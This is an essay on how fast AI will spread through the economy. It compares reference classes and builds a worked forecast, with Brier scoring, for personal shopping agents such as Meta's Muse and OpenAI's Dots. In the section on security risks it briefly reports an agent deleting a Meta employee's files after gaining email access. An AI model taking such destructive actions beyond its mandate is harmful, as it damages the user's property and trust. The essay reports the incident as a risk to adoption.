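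In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products, deciding to adopt them and spreading them through the economy are separate steps, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen. A better model shortens the early steps, but the later ones depend on how fast people learn and institutions change.

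Their central claim is that many of the limits lie outside the technology, so improving it can't remove them, even if AI starts to improve itself. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-20th-century equipment, although better equipment exists and the cost of not modernising is enormous.

Their critics answer that AI can do the work of adapting a firm to AI. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI could not do anything a person can, including managing other AIs. Developers could pay people to record themselves doing a job and train a model on the recordings. On this view, agents could connect the firm's systems, test the result and train the staff, and the delays would shrink as the agents improved.

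How much that would help depends on how much of the delay is work and how much is waiting for people to decide. Suppose a hospital needs 12 months to adopt an AI system: six to connect and test the software, three for legal approval and three for staff to learn it. If agents did the technical work in a tenth of the time, the project would take 6.6 months. If they also halved the other two stages by preparing documents and coaching staff, it would take 3.6. Adoption would then be more than three times as fast, which would make a large difference to a forecast. It would still take the hospital months, though, while a person can start using a chatbot in a minute.

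New firms can avoid much of this delay because they have no old processes to change. Electric motors also spread sooner in industries that were building new factories. So the critics could be right about the economy even if most existing firms adapt slowly, as long as customers can switch to new firms. Switching is easier in software than in hospitals or air traffic control, where new firms need a licence.

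Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI has progressed quickly on tasks whose results are easy to verify but far less on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected research papers that AI agents produced. These rejections are weaker evidence against the critics than they seem, because connecting two systems and testing the connection is closer to a verifiable task than writing original research, and the agents tested may soon be out of date.

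The evidence from 2026 points to slow or fast adoption depending on the measure. Workers still use generative AI for a small share of their hours, and few executives have seen any effect on productivity. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and compares the present to the first few years of a change that could take a century. But Anthropic's revenue, most of it from businesses, has grown 14-fold, which suggests that some firms are handing over work very fast. Surveys of workers' hours don't count the work that agents do alone.

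Narayanan and Kapoor have made their theory hard to refute. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended it "unless and until" a break with the past occurs, such as AI that improves itself. If AI transformed the economy within a few years, they could attribute that to such a break. Narayanan also made a firmer prediction, that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Kapoor had earlier told critics that 2027 would look much like 2025, which anyone can soon check.

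*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the slow-diffusion view, raises a more basic disagreement about whether developers can build general AI in the laboratory at all. If AI has to learn from use in real workplaces, slow adoption will also slow the technology, and capable agents will arrive later than the critics expect. If it doesn't, adoption could stay slow for years and then speed up once the agents are good enough. Until then, the adoption figures would look much the same in either case, so a smooth trend since 2022 cannot settle the question.

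### Is telecom the right comparison?

Critics of the telecom comparison can point out that chatbots are software, while most of the telecom services needed new equipment or a network of other users. The table shows what other reference classes would have predicted for around a product's fourth year. The computer figures come from US Census surveys, the Internet figure from the ITU and the electricity figure from David's work.

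| Reference class | Counting from | Use in the early years |
|---|---|---|
| Seven telecom services | each launch | median under 0.1% of people, at most 10%, after four years |
| Electricity, US | Edison's New York station, 1882 | 3% of homes in 1899, so far fewer in 1886 |
| Personal computers, US | the IBM PC, 1981 | 8% of homes in 1984; a quarter of workers used some kind of computer |
| Internet, US | wide commercial access, 1995 | 36% of people in 1999 |
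| AI services, US | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 50% of adults weekly in March 2026 |

The Internet comes closest for individuals, but its adoption figure depends on the starting date. Almost nobody was using it four years after 1983, when the network took its modern form. Counting from 1995, the Internet's start resembled ChatGPT's, because many people already had a computer and a telephone line.

As a reference class, electricity, computers and the Internet have the weakness that all three succeeded, which is less true of the telecom cases. Someone choosing a reference class in 2022 could not know that chatbots would succeed too. Voice shopping, which also ran on devices people already owned, had failed. Giving equal weight to the telecom forecast of 2 percent and the Internet's 36 percent would have produced a forecast of 19 percent. That is still less than half the actual figure, but its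 error ratio of 0.4 is far better than the telecom forecast's 0.05. The equal weights are arbitrary, and the improvement comes from allowing for doubt about which reference class is right.

Electricity and computers are better guides than telecom to how firms will adopt AI, because firms also had to reorganise work to benefit from them. A quarter of American workers used a computer at work by 1984, yet national productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. A forecaster using this record in 2022 would have expected wide use by workers within a few years and little measurable effect on output, which is roughly what the surveys of 2026 show. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to a conference of historians, Vinsel (2026) likewise calls people's adoption of generative AI thoroughly normal.

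AI's normal adoption pattern so far is a poor guide to what happens next. Businesses had to reorganise their own work to benefit from computers and electricity. If AI agents can do a substantial part of that reorganising, the decade-long gap between wide use and measurable gains could shrink. Telecom remains the better comparison for anything that needs a new device, a second user or a long-term commitment to specific equipment, including the data centres that AI companies are building now.

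## A worked forecast for personal AI agents

A personal AI agent is a program that does errands for its user, such as booking travel, answering email or buying groceries, by operating websites and accounts itself. SpaceX, Meta and OpenAI each launched one in August or September 2026. Nobody yet knows whether these agents will become widely used, which makes them a fair test of the methods drawn from the telecom record. With the illustrative inputs below, about 7 percent of American adults would be buying something through an agent each month at the end of 2029. That figure is an average of very different outcomes, and the two most likely are about 15 percent and almost none.

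### The agents on sale in late 2026

Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. It is free for most uses. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), a user sends Muse a request as a message, and it opens websites and fills in forms on its own computer in Meta's cloud, even after the user closes the app. It asks permission before it sends an email or makes a purchase. It can pay with a card number that works only once, so the shop never gets the real one.

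OpenAI introduced its Dots agents on 29 September for ChatGPT subscribers paying $100 a month. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that the company opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December and began offering them in Britain and much of Europe. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, thinks OpenAI is aiming Dots mainly at work, and notes that chief executive Sam Altman called booking plane tickets "trivial" for such an agent. Dots could therefore become popular without leading to many more purchases.

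SpaceX's Grok Bot also does a lot of office work. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that it had 800,000 paid weekly users in early October, twice as many as in September.

Of the three companies, Meta has released the most useful figures on shopping. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse in a month and a half. About 25 percent of them used it on any given day. More than a quarter of users shopped with it, and the average purchase was over $200.

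Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported the 25 percent as the share who use Muse daily. Zuckerberg's wording could also mean that 25 percent use it on a given day, which could be true even if everyone used it only once every four days.

### The question, and why accounts are the wrong measure

A forecast needs a question that somebody can later answer, such as what share of American adults will report in December 2029 that an AI agent placed and paid for at least one order for them in the past 30 days. An order counts if the agent submitted it, even if the user approved it first, but not if the user pressed a "buy" button inside a chatbot. ChatGPT introduced that kind of checkout in September 2025, and CBS News reported that it handled one item at a time.

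A survey of 2,000 adults would measure a share of 2 percent to within about 0.6 percentage points. The forecaster should settle the survey's wording now, because wording changes have already made AI surveys hard to compare.

The number of Muse accounts is a poor measure of purchases, though it is convenient because Meta publishes it. The United States and Canada have about 300 million adults.

| Muse in October 2026 | People | Share of adults |
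|---|---|---|
| Set it up | 10 million | 3.3% |
| Used it on a given day | 2.5 million | 0.8% |
| Shopped with it, if a quarter of everyone who set it up did | 2.5 million | 0.8% |
| Shopped with it, if a quarter of one day's users did | 0.6 million | 0.2% |

The number of accounts is therefore 4 to 16 times the number of shoppers, and some of those shoppers may only have looked at products. Adding up accounts across companies would also double-count anyone who tried both Muse and Dots.

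Account totals also include people who have stopped using the product. OpenAI launched an earlier agent, ChatGPT Agent, in July 2025. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* reports that weekly paying users fell from a peak of 4 million at launch to fewer than 1 million within months. Many ChatGPT users could not work out what to do with the agent or did not know it existed.

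### The inputs and the result

Carey and Elton's formula multiplies the chance of take-off in each year by the use that would follow, then adds up the results. Here, take-off means the first year in which at least 2 percent of American adults, or about 5.4 million people, buy through an agent every month for three months in a row. All the inputs are illustrative judgements.

| Take-off | Chance | Share buying monthly in December 2029 | Contribution |
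|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.35 | 15% | 5.25 points |
| 2028 | 0.20 | 8% | 1.6 points |
| 2029 | 0.10 | 3% | 0.3 points |
| Later or never | 0.35 | counted as 0% | 0 |
| Expected share | | | about 7.2% |

For agents to take off in 2027, Muse and its rivals would need to attract roughly twice as many shoppers as Muse may already have, and keep them. This is plausible because agents need no new equipment and Muse is free to try. But ChatGPT Agent lost three-quarters of its users, and few people who bought something by voice did so again. Together, these facts suggest a chance of about one in three.

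The chance for 2028 depends mostly on whether shops adopt a common standard for dealing with agents. Meta is working on one with Shopify and Walmart, and a standard begun in late 2026 could plausibly be in wide use two years later. The chance for 2029 is lower because three years of promotion without take-off would suggest that people don't want the service, as repeated failures did for video telephones.

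That leaves a 35 percent chance of later or never. This is somewhat below the telecom failure rate of 40 to 70 percent because the question covers any company's agent.

The 15 percent estimate is based on how fast AI services spread after ChatGPT's release. Half of American adults were using one weekly in March 2026, about three years and four months later. December 2029 will be about as long after the launch of Muse. If agents spread as fast, and 30 percent of their users bought something through them each month, 15 percent of adults would be buyers. The 30 percent is slightly above Muse's early figure because it assumes that more shops will accept agents by then. It could easily be too high, since later users may be less keen than the first ones. With one year less of growth, there would be perhaps half as many buyers. If agents took off in 2029, the share would be just above the 2 percent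 threshold.

The first row contributes nearly three-quarters of the result. If only 15 percent of users bought each month, that row's level would be 7.5 percent, and the expected share would fall to about 4.5 percent with the other rows unchanged.

### Telecom alone and chatbots alone

Of the seven telecom services, only Minitel reached more than 1 percent of people within about four years. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives a 2 in 9 chance, or 0.22, that a new service will do the same. About 10 percent of French people used Minitel at that stage. If an agent reached the same share and 30 percent of its users bought something through it each month, 3 percent of people would be monthly buyers.

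Chatbots are a single success, so the same rule gives them a chance of 2 in 3.

| Reference class | Chance of take-off by the end of 2029 | Share buying monthly if it happens | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom only | 0.22 | 3% | 0.7% |
| Mixed, as above | 0.65 | 3% to 15% | 7.2% |
| Chatbots only | 0.67 | 15% | 10% |

The forecast varies about fifteenfold depending on the choice of reference class. A forecaster who assumed success, as most published forecasters do, would predict 15 percent based on the chatbot record.

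Neither class fits well. People can use an agent on a phone they already own, as they can a chatbot. But an agent that buys things also needs shops to accept it, much as a videotex terminal needed publishers. The chatbot class also leaves out features that did poorly despite ChatGPT's large audience. a16z's *State of Consumer AI 2025*, a review by a venture capital firm, argues that none of the new experiences OpenAI added that year, including one for shopping research, had broken through in use or retention.

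Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* found that the number of ChatGPT messages grew faster than the number of weekly users between June 2024 and June 2025. People who already use a chatbot are giving it more to do, and that favours agents, whose adoption depends on people doing so.

### What the companies have forecast

Zuckerberg expects Muse to serve "billions of people" but gave no date. Meta has a more definite plan to build capacity for more than a billion users over the next few years. A billion is about 27 percent of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps each day. If the same share of American adults used Muse in 2029 and 30 percent of those users bought monthly, about 8 percent of American adults would be monthly buyers.

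That is close to the worked forecast, but Meta's plan assumes success, so it should be compared with the 15 percent for early take-off. The 15 percent is higher partly because it covers every company's agents, and partly because it assumes Americans will take up agents as fast as they took up chatbots.

Zuckerberg's revenue forecast is harder to reach. Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its existing apps, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more, mostly because of shopping. Suppose the target is $300 a year and Meta takes 3 percent of each sale. The average user would then have to spend $10,000 a year through Muse, which is 50 purchases of $200. Subscriptions would reduce that amount, but only about a quarter of users now shop with Muse.

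OpenAI's record with agents is a reason for caution. Palazzolo and Muppidi report in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* that the company wanted 10 percent of weekly ChatGPT users to use ChatGPT Agent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that autumn, so the goal was roughly 80 million people, 20 times the agent's peak of 4 million. Those 4 million were about 11 percent of paying subscribers, so if the 10 percent goal had applied only to subscribers, OpenAI would have met it at launch and missed it a few months later.

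### Observations that should change the forecast

Repeat purchases are the most useful early sign of take-off. If fewer than half of first-time buyers buy again within three months, the chance of take-off in 2027 should drop from 0.35 to perhaps 0.15. One bad month is not enough to justify that cut. *Has the ChatGPT bubble burst?* (Gordon, 2023) reported that ChatGPT's traffic had fallen for the first time, but ChatGPT went on to reach 1.2 billion weekly users.

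Businesses could slow the adoption of agents even if customers like using them. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects businesses to adopt agents unevenly because some don't want to lose direct contact with customers. If several large retailers followed Resy, the chances for 2027 and 2028 should both fall by about half. If most large retailers adopted the common standard, the chance for 2028 should rise.

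The effect of liability rules is harder to predict. Purchases that Muse makes through Link, Stripe's payment service, come with free cover for lost or damaged goods and a return guarantee on eligible items. A law that made agent providers pay for mistaken orders would reassure buyers, but providers might respond by limiting what agents can buy. The forecaster should see how providers respond before changing the numbers.

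A security failure would probably delay take-off more than prevent it. Axios describes an agent that deleted a Meta employee's files after gaining access to the employee's email. Requiring the user's approval before each purchase lowers the risk of unwanted orders, but people who approve dozens of requests may stop reading them. If a theft through an agent led a large provider to suspend purchases, the forecast should move some of the probability of take-off from 2027 to 2028.

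Users may also come to use agents mainly for something other than shopping, as videotex subscribers did. Muse's second most common use, after shopping, is connecting to services such as email and calendars. If agents became popular mainly for that, the estimate that 30 percent of users buy would be too high, and the forecast for purchases should fall even as the number of users rose.

Computing costs could limit free use. Elon Musk called the cost of running Grok Bot "unsustainably high relative to revenue", and *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer. But costs are falling quickly. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to cost less than a tenth as much to run within a year. If Muse's costs are still far above that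 at the end of 2027, Meta may have to restrict the free version.

Time alone should also change the forecast. If 2027 ends without take-off, the forecaster has to divide the chances of the remaining outcomes by 0.65 so that they add up to 1 again. The chance of take-off is then 0.31 in 2028 and 0.15 in 2029, and the expected share falls from 7.2 to 2.9 percent. A confirmed take-off in 2027 would instead raise the expected share to 15 percent.

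### Recording and scoring it

The forecaster should write down the date, the exact question, the survey that will settle it, the full table of probabilities and a reason for each number. Later changes should go in as new entries, so that nobody mistakes a revised forecast for the original.

The Brier score measures how accurate a set of probability forecasts was. It is the average, across yes-or-no questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

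The table contains three such forecasts, which give agents a 0.35 chance of taking off by the end of 2027, 0.55 by the end of 2028 and 0.65 by the end of 2029. Suppose take-off comes in 2028.

| Take-off by the end of | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.1225 |
| 2028 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.2025 |
| 2029 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.1225 |
| Brier score | | | 0.149 |

A promoter who was certain of take-off in 2027 would score 0.33, worse than someone who always answered 0.5. The three questions are closely related, so one good score is weak evidence of skill. A forecaster needs a record across many products to show skill.

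The Brier score does not measure the accuracy of the forecast level of use, so that forecast needs an error ratio. If take-off came in 2028 and 4 percent of adults were buying through agents in December 2029, the forecast of 8 percent for that case would have been double the actual figure.
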